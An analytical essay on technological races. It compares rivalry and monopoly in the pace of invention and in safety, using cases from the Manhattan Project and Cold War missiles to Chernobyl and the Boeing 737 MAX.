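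Milner and Solstad estimate that adoption in the rest of the world grew 1.8 percentage points a year less during the Cold War than at other times with the same concentration. Most countries seem to have faced weaker pressure to modernise even during an intense race to invent weapons.

In her earlier article, *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998), Koubi found that states in such a race spend most when they are level. The leader spends more than the laggard, but both increase their efforts when the laggard catches up. In the 1999 article, by contrast, the laggard makes the greater effort.

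That result is more convincing than either ranking because patent-race models also predict the most effort between close rivals. The disagreement over laggards matters because a large lead ends a race only if the laggard gives up. A state has an additional reason to continue because it may lose its security if it loses an arms race, whereas a firm that loses a patent loses profits. A state can also keep racing because it wrongly believes it is behind. The United States increased research spending sharply after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, although it was ahead in bombers and nuclear weapons.

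Koubi adds that states can agree to limit research on a new weapon only early in a race, before anyone has made a major breakthrough. A leader close to success would give up too much by stopping.

### The case for a dominant power

A different tradition in international relations holds that the world economy works best with one dominant state. Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that some state has to keep markets open and lend during crises, and that the Depression was so severe because Britain was no longer able to do this and the United States was unwilling. George Modelski and William Thompson traced a series of dominant powers, from Portugal to the United States, that each led the important new industries of its time. A large, secure leader can pay for research whose benefits are far in the future, and open trade helps other countries acquire the results.

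In 2001, Daniel Drezner agreed that a leading state's position depends on its technology, but he thought states with decentralised institutions were better at staying ahead. If he is right, a dominant state is best able to keep its technological lead when there is competition at home. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in much of this literature. Britain's lead in cotton textiles and steam power helped make it dominant, so the fact that a dominant power had the best technology does not show that dominance produced it.

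There is better evidence that a leader can spread technology. Between 1952 and 1958, the United States took Italian managers to see its factories as part of the aid programme that followed the Marshall Plan. Michela Giorcelli (2019) compared firms that took part with similar firms that had applied but lost their eligibility when the US government cut the budget. Sales, employment and productivity kept growing for at least 15 years in the firms that sent managers. The benefits were shorter-lived in firms that received only American machines.

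American aid was also meant to strengthen Western Europe against communism, so this is partly an effect of rivalry. A leading country without a rival might have been less generous, and one that sees the recipient as a future rival may refuse to help at all. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) modelled a leading country that could share useful technology with a poorer one while both arm themselves. In the model, the leader gains from blocking the transfer when the technological gap is large, property is insecure and the poorer country could absorb little of the technology. Data on sanctions and cross-border patenting from 1995 to 2018 fit the model.

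Some military technologies can spread despite secrecy. In *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, Schmid (2017) used patents and found no support for the common view that features of the defence industry keep its inventions from reaching others. He also found no evidence that technologies owned by government agencies spread less readily than those owned by firms. Technologies from organisations with more technical experience spread faster. However, patent studies like this one provide little evidence about secret weapons.

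### Does it matter who is first?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks both traditions pay too much attention to who invents things. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, through its whole economy. Spreading them takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers and close links between universities and industry.

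Before the First World War, Germany dominated the new synthetic dye industry, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained far more software engineers. In a separate article, Ding writes that the Soviet Union's impressive inventions spread poorly through its economy.

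Ding's argument is persuasive for economic growth over several decades. It applies less well to a weapon that could decide a war within months, because being first may matter more than using the technology widely. Ding's argument also suggests that rivalry only partly explains adoption. A frightened government can vote for railways within a year, as Sweden's did, but training a generation of engineers takes longer.

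The claims about rivalry and dominance conflict less when invention is considered separately from adoption. A close contest between two powerful states can produce a lot of military research even when most other countries are far behind. It can also lead those states to equip their allies, as the United States did in Italy, while withholding the most dangerous technologies. The evidence for these effects is stronger than for the broader claim that equality among states speeds up adoption everywhere, which depends on a single history of about 190 years. The evidence does not support the claim that more great powers would produce more inventions.

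## Should a government run one programme or several?

A government that fears a foreign rival has to decide whether to fund one technical route or several, and whether to put the work under one organisation or let its agencies compete. These choices are separate. The Manhattan Project pursued many routes under one organisation that controlled the money and the decisions, while in Germany several groups worked on much the same route.

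### Nelson's case for parallel development

In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, thought the Air Force specified whole weapons too early and relied on poor estimates. One of them, Richard Nelson, developed a model of when it is worth funding several approaches at once. He set it out in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) and published a journal article on the subject in 1961.

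Suppose there are three routes to a weapon, each with a 30 percent chance of working, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 66 percent. Trying them one after another would give the same chance but could take three times as long as trying them all at once.

The gain is smaller if the routes share a weakness. Suppose they all rely on a scientific assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being right. If it is right, each route independently has a 60 percent chance of working, and if it is wrong, none works. A single route still has a 30 percent chance, but three together have a 46.8 percent chance (0.5 × (1 − 0.4³)), and no number of routes can raise the chance above 50 percent.

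A fixed budget can cancel the gain from running several routes. If a route's chance of success is proportional to its funding, splitting the money equally among three routes gives each a 0.1 chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is lower than the 0.3 chance of one fully funded route. The table compares the three situations.

| Routes | Independent, each fully funded | Shared assumption, each fully funded | Independent, one budget split equally |
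|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 28% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 27% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% | 27% |

The last column may be too pessimistic, since the first part of a budget often achieves more than the last. Three routes are better than one if each still has more than about an 11 percent chance of success after the budget is split. A route that needs an enormous factory before it produces anything could easily fall below that.

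Nelson proposed running several routes in parallel while they are cheap and dropping the weaker ones as estimates improve. If an early prototype costs $10 million and full development costs $200 million, building three prototypes and fully developing one design costs $230 million, while fully developing all three costs $600 million. He thought the case for parallel work was clearest when the technical advance was large, the best route was very uncertain and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011) similarly concluded in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that when a few successes are worth far more than the rest, the best number of attempts falls as each attempt becomes more expensive.

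*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND researchers expected little benefit from pursuing more than three or four routes at once. Nelson thought parallel development made sense only under time pressure, and that a government with more time should do more basic research before developing anything.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on who owns the routes. A single owner can choose how many to fund but may fund too few, while competing owners may together fund too many, just as a patent race can attract too much research.

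### The Manhattan Project: many routes, one owner

General Leslie Groves took charge of the American bomb project in September 1942. The next month he asked its scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25 or 50 percent, but they told him they might be wrong by a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anything from 10 to 1,000.

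Scientists had identified seven ways to separate uranium-235, which could fuel a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. Plutonium, which reactors could make, was an alternative fuel. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the project's leaders, warned that dropping any of the five methods still being considered might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The leaders soon narrowed the uranium methods to electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion, and kept plutonium as a backup.

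They then went much further than Nelson's advice to run parallel work in the cheap early stages. By November 1942 they had decided to skip pilot plants and go straight from research to full-scale production. The project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Gaseous diffusion took roughly $510 million, electromagnetic separation $480 million and the plutonium plants $390 million. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost about $75 million.

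By mid-1944 the project was close to failure. Neither method of enriching uranium was working well enough. Los Alamos had concentrated on a "gun" bomb, which fires one piece of nuclear material into another. But the first plutonium from a reactor split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would have fizzled before the pieces met. Lenfle describes the project as having no material for its gun design and no design that could use its plutonium.

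Two neglected routes helped to rescue the project. A small group at Los Alamos had been studying implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. In July 1944 the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, took two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around it. Oppenheimer had also suggested reviving thermal diffusion, a uranium method that the project had rejected at the start. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but its product could feed the other plants. Groves ordered a thermal diffusion plant to be built in 90 days. It cost about $16 million. By April 1945 the uranium was passing through all three processes in turn.

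Nelson had treated the routes as alternatives, but the Manhattan Project solved the problem by combining them. Single ownership made this easier because Groves could order one plant to supply another without negotiating with a competitor. However, thermal diffusion was available in 1944 only because Philip Abelson had continued to develop it for the Navy, outside the project. A stricter monopoly might have shut down his work as duplication.

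The United States tested its first bomb, an implosion design, on 16 July 1945, less than three years after Groves took charge. It dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later. The uranium route alone would have produced one bomb at almost the same time, though the next would have taken much longer. Nobody could have known this in 1942, so it does not show that the plutonium plants were a mistake.

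### Why the German effort stalled

The German army took control of uranium research in September 1939 but never combined it into a single programme. Kurt Diebner led the army's own group and Werner Heisenberg worked in Leipzig and Berlin. Paul Harteck had a group in Hamburg, and even the Post Office paid for nuclear research.

Diebner and Heisenberg competed for the same scarce uranium metal and heavy water, a rare form of water that helps sustain a chain reaction. In early 1945 Heisenberg's last reactor, which contained 664 uranium cubes, came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction. Timothy Koeth and Miriam Hiebert argued in 2019 that about 400 more cubes, which Diebner's group held, might have been enough. But Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved a chain reaction in December 1942, and Germany had no large plant for producing bomb material. Division among the groups may explain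 why Germany had no working reactor in 1945, but even with one, it would still have been years from a bomb.

A lack of resources explains more of the German nuclear project's failure. In early 1942 the army concluded that nuclear research would not affect the war and gave up control of it. When Heisenberg and his colleagues met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that June, they asked for very little. A common estimate puts the project's cost at 8 million reichsmarks, or about $2 million, roughly a thousandth of what the American project cost. The historian Mark Walker has argued that German and American research had reached a similar stage before these decisions. If he is right, Germany's choice not to build factories mattered more than quarrels among its physicists.

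Scientific mistakes and losses contributed too. In 1941 a German measurement wrongly suggested that graphite, which Fermi used in his reactor, would not work. The main German groups therefore depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies sabotaged and bombed. This dependence is the shared weakness in Nelson's arithmetic, since another group that needed the same heavy water was hardly a separate route. The Nazis had driven out many Jewish physicists, some of whom joined the Allied project.

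Heisenberg later implied that he and his colleagues had been reluctant to give Hitler a bomb. In August 1945, British officers secretly recorded the captive scientists as they learned about Hiroshima. Their disbelief, and Heisenberg's confused first estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed, suggest that they had not known how to build one. Historians still disagree about their motives, but Germany's failure to build a bomb can be explained without reluctance.

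### American missiles in the 1950s

The Air Force competed with the Army and Navy over missiles, and it also created competition within its own programme. In October 1955 the Air Force hired the Martin company to build Titan, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), as a backup to Atlas, according to the National Park Service's *First Generation ICBMs*. Sceptics feared that Atlas would crumple when its engines fired, because its paper-thin steel skin kept its shape only under pressure. Titan had a conventional frame and two stages.

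Neufeld (1990), in a history for the Air Force, reports that Trevor Gardner, the official who championed the ICBM, told critics of parallel development that it insured against failure and saved time through competition. When officials considered cutting Titan in 1956, the programme's commander, Bernard Schriever, replied that this could delay Atlas, because engineers were testing parts for both missiles together.

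But the largest acceleration of Atlas happened before the Titan programme began, so Titan cannot explain it. *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes what happened. In 1953 the Air Force did not expect Atlas to enter service until after 1965. RAND then proposed relaxing the required accuracy from about 1,500 feet to two or three miles, along with other design changes, and estimated that this would save at least five years. Lighter nuclear warheads had made a smaller missile possible, and in May 1954 the Air Force gave Atlas its highest priority. Atlas entered service in September 1959. Relaxed requirements, lighter warheads and more money therefore explain much of the speed.

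Thor and Jupiter are a better test of competition between services. In November 1955 the Defense Department approved two missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles, Thor for the Air Force and Jupiter for the Army and Navy. The Army had an experienced rocket team under Wernher von Braun but little military need for such a long range. *Whose Role is it Anyway* (Deveraux 2021) describes an April 1956 meeting at which the Army's chief of staff admitted to President Eisenhower that the Army had no clear plan for using Jupiter. That November, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson gave the Air Force sole responsibility for operating land-based missiles of this range, but the Army went on developing Jupiter.

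The Army fired each Jupiter missile on the ground before launching it. The Air Force was in a greater hurry and launched Thor missiles for more than a year before it ran a complete one for a full burn on a test stand. GAO compared the two programmes' results up to May 1958.

| | Thor | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in flight tests | 14 | 8 |
| Exploded on the launch stand | 4 | 0 |
| Completed their planned flight time | 4 | 4 |

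The samples are small and the missiles differed, so testing may not explain the whole gap. Even so, GAO could judge Thor against Jupiter, which would not have been possible with a single programme. Wood, drawing on Tullock, describes this benefit of comparison.

The Air Force made poor use of that comparison. Thor, Jupiter and Atlas all had engines from the same company, and a fault in the fuel pumps caused eight failures across the missile programmes. In February 1958 the Army postponed Jupiter launches until it had fixed the fault, and no later Jupiter failed because of it. The Air Force kept launching and lost one Atlas and one Thor in failures that GAO thought the Air Force could have avoided without delaying the tests. GAO's report is not a balanced history, because GAO was looking for management faults and the Air Force had denied it important records. But the episode shows that two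 missiles can share a weakness, and that one service may not adopt another's solution.

In August 1957 Wilson appointed a committee to choose between Thor and Jupiter or combine them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Missile Hoax*, which took the Air Force's side, argued that the Pentagon should drop a second programme once it was no longer competitive. Even if the services had agreed on that rule, they could still have disagreed about which missile was no longer competitive. The committee reached no agreement, and after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October, the Pentagon put both missiles into production. The Air Force called this wasteful and asked for more Thors instead of Jupiters, but it had to operate both.

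In a 1963 hearing reproduced in *Operation Pot Pie* (1963), a congressman complained that the Air Force was about to discard 45 Jupiters it had withdrawn from Turkey and Italy. The Air Force was considering using more than 60 Thors to launch spacecraft, partly because it had more experience using them that way. Thor became the basis of the long-lived Delta rockets, according to Spaceline's *Thor Fact Sheet*. Jupiter provided some insurance and a useful comparison, but the government paid for a second production line after most of the technical uncertainty had gone.

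The Navy made better use of its independence. It decided that liquid-fuelled rockets did not suit ships, so it left the Jupiter programme in 1956 to develop the solid-fuelled Polaris. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960. A single missile agency might have funded solid fuel too, but the Navy could pursue it without persuading the Army or Air Force. Unlike Jupiter, Polaris added a new military capability because an enemy could not easily find it.

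*When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) contrasts Polaris with the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project's managers explored several solutions at once because they faced unknowns they could not foresee, while Polaris's managers concentrated on controlling the design process. Rivalry between the armed services helped secure support for Polaris, but its managers did not need to build every promising design.

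### Two ways of going to the Moon

Three powerful men shaped the Soviet Moon programme. Sergei Korolev led the N-1 Moon rocket, Valentin Glushko was the leading engine designer, and Vladimir Chelomei ran a competing missile and space organisation. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon* describes Korolev and Chelomei competing for favour in the Kremlin, where Chelomei had gained influence by hiring Khrushchev's son.

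The most damaging dispute was over fuel. Korolev wanted very cold propellants, which would lift more, while Glushko preferred ones that military missiles could store for long periods. Siddiqi (2014) reports in *Fighting Each Other* that the two men nearly came to blows and eventually stopped speaking. Kuznetsov, who won the engine contest of 1962, was new to rocket engines. Each of his engines produced about 150 tons of thrust, compared with 690 tons for each main engine of the American Saturn V, so the N-1's first stage needed 30.

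Coordinating the 30 engines in the N-1's first stage required extensive testing, but a test stand for the whole stage would have been too expensive and taken too long. Air & Space recounts that the Soviets launched the N-1 four times between 1969 and 1972 without ever firing the complete first stage on the ground. All four launches failed before the first stage finished burning. Korolev's organisation was also building a military missile, and two successive defence ministers opposed the Moon landing.

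Meanwhile, the Soviets ran separate programmes to land cosmonauts on the Moon and to fly them around it, although the two could have shared much of their work. In 1967, five years after Glushko lost the engine contest, he and Chelomei also won approval for another Moon rocket, the UR-700. The government soon cancelled it, so it probably wasted less money than the feud over engines and the separate programme to fly around the Moon.

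NASA also considered several ways of reaching the Moon, but in 1962 it chose one in which a small lander would leave a larger craft in lunar orbit and return to it. NASA then committed most of its money to that plan. It had spent about $25 billion on Apollo by 1973, which was enough to pay for testing each Saturn V stage on the ground before flight. NASA's approach was closer to Nelson's advice than the Soviet one, because NASA compared its options while they were still mostly on paper.

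A unified Soviet programme would have had a better chance, since it could have kept Glushko's engineers and combined the two lunar projects. It would still have begun three years late with much less money. According to Air & Space, the chaotic management mattered more than the late start. The shortage of money is harder to dismiss, because a richer programme could have absorbed the cost of the feud and still built the test stand.

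### Racing against a rival that is not there

The Soviet Moon programme was real, but by 1963 many Western politicians and journalists thought it was a fraud, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race*. In two other cases, the Americans made the opposite mistake and raced a rival that barely existed.

In November 1944, an intelligence mission found evidence in Strasbourg that ended Allied fears of a German bomb, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the project's original purpose had gone, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. By then American leaders had other uses for the bomb, including ending the war with Japan and strengthening their position against the Soviet Union. The factories were also nearly complete, so stopping would have saved only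 a small part of the cost.

The "missile gap" was a belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in ICBMs, or soon would be. It influenced American plans, and Neufeld describes Air Force planners in 1959 weighing how different missile schedules would affect the gap. Spy satellites helped to disprove the belief. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, fewer than the United States had. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

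Fear of a rival can also make officials reluctant to cancel any programme. The Pentagon had suspended production of Thor and Jupiter while its committee tried to choose between them, but after Sputnik it produced both.

### Owners, routes and the power to stop

The next table puts the four cases side by side, with Apollo as the comparison for the Soviet Moon programme.

| Case | Owner | Routes | Rivalry at home | Resources | Result |
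|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One | Several for both materials and bomb designs | Little | About $1.9 billion | Two types of bomb in 1945 |
| German uranium effort | Several groups | Mainly heavy-water reactors | For uranium and heavy water | About $2 million | No working reactor |
| American missiles | Three services | Liquid and solid fuel, several designs | Strong | About $7 billion for the Air Force alone by May 1960 | Working missiles, some redundant |
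| Soviet Moon programme | One state, feuding bureaus | Competing rockets and lunar projects | Strong | Small compared with Apollo | No crewed landing |
| Apollo | One | Several on paper, one in development | Among contractors | About $25 billion | Landing in 1969 |

The number of organisations running programmes is a poor predictor of success. The missile services, the German groups and the Soviet designers all competed, but only the missile services succeeded. Funding is a better predictor, since the successful programmes were all well funded. But governments also give more money to projects that seem to be working, so some of the funding may be a result of success.

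Pursuing several routes helped most when the science was uncertain and there was enough money for all of them, as in the Manhattan Project. Apollo needed fewer because its engineers understood the basic principles of rockets. In both programmes, it mattered that someone could end a failing route and move its people elsewhere. Oppenheimer did this within weeks when the plutonium gun failed, but the Soviet leadership let Glushko return with another Moon rocket. Central control does not guarantee good decisions about which routes to stop. The Manhattan Project rejected thermal diffusion too early, and if the Air Force had cancelled Titan in 1956, it would have lost the basis for Titan II, which could launch in about 30 seconds instead of 15 minutes.

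Four cases cannot separate these influences. The programmes differed in budget, science, political system and urgency, and historians chose to study them because they were famous. Comparing only the American missiles removes some of these differences. The Air Force owned both Atlas and Titan, while Thor and Jupiter had different owners, but all four missiles were built against the same enemy in the same decade. All four entered service, so a single owner was not necessary for success. The clearer difference was in how well the programmes learned from one another. The Air Force tested parts for Atlas and Titan together, but it kept launching missiles with a pump fault that the Army had paused its own launches to fix.

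## Did rivalry or monopoly produce safer technology in the past?

The US Army and Air Force were in the same missile race in 1958, but only the Army stopped launching to fix a faulty pump. So rivalry alone does not determine whether people act on a known danger. Accident inquiries tend to identify three causes. Haste leads people to skip work they know would reduce the risk. Secrecy keeps a warning from someone who could have acted on it. The third is the lack of an independent check, meaning a person or body that can stop the work and has no stake in the schedule. Most disasters involve more than one of these, so the most informative cases are those in which one cause is absent.

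### Two spacecraft in 1967

On 27 January 1967, three astronauts died in a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal for the first crewed Apollo flight, later called Apollo 1. Their cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inwards, the pressure from the fire held it shut.

The danger was known by 1964. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site, describes a survey from that year in which Emmanuel Roth warned NASA that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn in such a cabin. The same year, Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American Aviation, which was building the spacecraft, wrote in a journal that the risk was especially great on the launch pad.

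The programme was also behind schedule. In December 1965 its director, Samuel Phillips, wrote to North American, severely criticising its management, and *Time* reported that NASA had considered taking away part of the company's work. According to NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* (1967), the company delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders still outstanding. Test staff received 209 pages of revised procedures the evening before the rehearsal. The board thought this left them too little time to learn the procedures but did not contribute to the accident.

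Neither of the main official inquiries named schedule pressure as a cause of the Apollo 1 fire. The review board found that the organisations responsible for the test had never identified it as hazardous. Any of them could have stopped it, but none saw a reason to. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, in *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), blamed "overconfidence and complacency" after years of safe flights with pure oxygen. It also defended the target date for the Moon landing as essential to good management.

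Committee members Edward Brooke and Charles Percy suggested that North American may have felt that once NASA had signed the contract, it had no other supplier. If they were right, too little competition between firms contributed to poor work in a programme that was racing a foreign state.

Six weeks after the Apollo 1 fire, Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, said on Polish radio that American haste had caused it and that the Soviet Union was not in such a hurry. By then, all three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft had gone badly wrong, according to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*. One spacecraft was lost during re-entry, one launch ended in an explosion on the pad, and the third capsule came down with a hole in its heat shield. Most of the designers Vasily Mishin consulted still recommended putting a crew on the next flight. Ivan Prudnikov, a department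 chief, objected that the improved heat shield needed more testing.

On 14 April, engineers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft due to fly. The State Commission could have postponed the launch but approved it. Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 on 23 April and died the next day when his main parachute jammed and the reserve became tangled.

The Soviet inquiry attributed the crash to a design fault that let air pressure in the cabin squeeze the parachute's container. The Space Review also blames the push to end a two-year gap in crewed flights, the approach of political anniversaries and a system that discouraged dissent. Mishin denied in 1990 that deadlines had caused errors. None of the three objectors named in The Space Review had foreseen the parachute fault, which had stayed hidden in the third capsule because a hole let the pressure equalise. But heeding their caution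 could still have saved Komarov, because another uncrewed flight would have tested the parachute with a pressurised cabin.

The evidence of haste is stronger for Soyuz 1 than for Apollo 1, because Soviet officials knew that the tests had failed and flew a crew anyway. Secrecy protected those officials from outside criticism. The details of Komarov's death remained largely hidden for decades, according to Smithsonian Magazine. NASA was not fully open either. Senator Walter Mondale accused its officials of trying to mislead Congress about Phillips's criticisms, which the committee first obtained from an unofficial source.

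After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA set up a flight safety office independent of the Apollo programme office, and Congress required an outside advisory panel. NASA also removed most of the flammable material from the cabin and waited until October 1968 to fly a crew, but still landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969.

### Windscale and the hydrogen bomb

The British government decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, and it hurried partly because it wanted to test one before an international agreement banned every country from doing so. The two plutonium-producing reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, also had to make tritium for the programme. To do this, operators loaded them with cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy that burned easily.

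Neutrons displaced atoms in the reactors' graphite, causing it to store energy. Operators had to heat the graphite periodically to release this energy. Earlier releases had been uneven, which should have been a warning. The instruments were not in the right places to find the hottest spots, and operators had no detailed manual for the procedure. On 8 October 1957 they heated one reactor a second time because they thought the release was dying away. Two days later they discovered that the reactor was on fire. The government banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland.

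William Penney, who led the design of Britain's nuclear weapons, chaired the official inquiry. It concluded that the second heating had come too soon and too quickly, and also criticised the instruments and the organisation. It did not name the bomb's deadline as the cause. The historian Lorna Arnold later gave more weight to the weapons programme's demands on an overstretched staff. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld Penney's full report, which became public only in 1988.

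The Atomic Energy Authority ran the reactors, met the military's production targets and judged its own safety. Only its own managers could have stopped the heating. In 1959 Parliament created an inspectorate to license reactors but exempted the Authority's own.

Windscale's best safeguard was the filters on its chimneys. John Cockcroft, who ran the research laboratory at Harwell and was outside the production organisation, insisted on adding them when construction was well advanced. Engineers called the filters "Cockcroft's folly", but they caught much of the radioactive dust.

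### Two navies in the same race

The Soviet navy hurried K-19, its first nuclear-powered submarine with ballistic missiles, into service to match the American Polaris. K-19 joined the fleet in November 1960, the month of the first Polaris patrol, despite many warnings. Several workers had died during construction, the crew had mistakenly bent one of the reactor's control rods, and water had entered the reactor compartment on a trial dive because the builders had left out a gasket.

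On 4 July 1961, a cooling pipe failed in one of the two reactors on the Soviet submarine K-19. The submarine had no backup cooling system, so the crew built one at sea while exposed to intense radiation. Eight men died within three weeks. Careless welding may have cracked the pipe, or it may have failed because the builders had once tested it at twice the permitted pressure after failing to connect a gauge. The navy could have refused to accept the submarine, but it was under pressure from the government, which wanted the submarine at sea. The inquiry was secret, so the evidence about the schedule comes mainly from officers' later accounts.

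The US Navy was in the same race and also put its reactors under a single authority, an office called Naval Reactors. The office has controlled them since the programme began in the late 1940s, and Hyman Rickover led it until 1982. By its own count, it has overseen more than 7,000 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident. The Soviet navy had several reactor accidents, including one that killed nine men in 1968 and another that killed ten in 1985. Because both navies were monopolies with a powerful rival, neither the number of developers nor the race explains the difference.

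Rickover had the authority to stop work, and he used it in September 1954, when a small steam pipe burst aboard the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, in dock. The shipyard had used the wrong kind of pipe and could not tell where else it had done so. Rickover made the yard replace all the suspect pipe, although he badly wanted to get *Nautilus* to sea.

Rickover's office was responsible for each naval reactor from design to disposal, so it could not leave a design fault for another organisation to deal with. It selected and trained the officers who ran the reactors. Its representatives in shipyards and laboratories reported directly to Rickover, and submarine captains had to tell him about even minor faults. In 1982 a presidential order gave the office's director a term of eight years, which makes it harder for an impatient admiral to remove a cautious director.

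Naval Reactors had some outside checks. Rickover held positions in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and an independent committee of experts reviewed his reactor designs. But the system relied heavily on his judgement, and a careless director with the same powers could have done great harm.

The office's record also depends on a narrow definition of an accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. A leak probably led the reactor to shut down, which left the submarine without enough power to surface. The Navy does not count this as a reactor accident, although Rickover later changed the procedures for restarting a reactor.

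### Chernobyl's unreported and uncorrected fault

The operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were under no pressure from foreign competitors when reactor 4 exploded on 26 April 1986. The accident is therefore a good test of whether a monopoly is safe when it is not racing a rival. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), an expert group's report for the International Atomic Energy Agency, is the most important official reassessment.

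The reactor's emergency shutdown could briefly strengthen the nuclear reaction. Each control rod had a length of graphite below its neutron-absorbing section, with water beneath the graphite. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite displaced this water, which had been absorbing neutrons. The reaction in the lower part of the reactor therefore sped up before the rod's absorbing section arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

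Engineers had noticed this effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. Forgotten Chernobyl includes a translation of a letter about it that the designer's institute sent in February 1984. The IAEA group reports that the chief designer told the other plants about the effect and promised design changes but never made them. The plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended either, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

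On 25 April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl began reducing the reactor's power for a shutdown and a turbine test. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer supervising the test, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the grid dispatcher made them wait until 23:00 because another power station was late starting up. The reactor spent about 11 hours at half power with its emergency cooling disconnected. After midnight, its power fell almost to zero. The operators partly restored it and continued with too few control rods in the core. When they triggered the shutdown, the power surged.

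Soviet experts at first blamed the operators for breaking rules. The IAEA group found that some of the operators' actions had been permitted, and it emphasized the reactor's design, poor communication and unclear responsibility more. It did not identify schedule pressure as a main cause. Dyatlov could have abandoned the test when the power collapsed, and the designer or the regulator could have required changes to the control rods years earlier.

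The Soviet state owned the designer, the plant and the regulator but divided responsibility among them. Different ministries ran Ignalina and Chernobyl. At Naval Reactors, a report of the same fault would have gone to an office that could correct the design, change the operating rules and keep every affected reactor shut down in the meantime.

In a competitive industry, safety warnings may not reach the people who need them. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that this could happen again, but the warning did not reach other plants in time. Eighteen months later, a similar failure led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American electricity companies remained separate after the accident, but they created an institute to inspect one another's plants and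 share reports of faults.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling aircraft with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering an entirely new design, but within weeks it decided instead to put new engines on its 737, which first flew in 1967, and sell it as the 737 MAX.

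The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing had promised airlines that their 737 pilots would not need simulator training for the MAX, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the training was needed. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

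A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 after a faulty sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346.

The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX gave schedule and cost pressure a more prominent role than the official inquiries into Apollo 1 or Windscale had. It listed production pressure from competition with Airbus among the main causes of the crashes, along with concealment and the FAA's reliance on Boeing employees for much of the certification work. Boeing could have redesigned MCAS at any time, and the FAA could have refused certification or grounded the MAX after the first crash.

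Competition also did not penalise Boeing quickly, because Airbus had years of unfilled orders and airlines that distrusted the MAX could not easily switch. The crashes eventually cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but the prospect of such a loss had not made its managers careful enough. Airbus was under the same competitive pressure and had no comparable disaster with the A320neo, so rivalry did not make the crashes inevitable. *The Safety Culture of the Regulator* (McBride, 2021) cites the MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident as reasons to examine the culture of regulators as well as that of the organisations they oversee.

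### Separating the three causes

The next table compares the cases on haste, the flow of warnings and independent checks.

| Case | Haste | What happened to warnings | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
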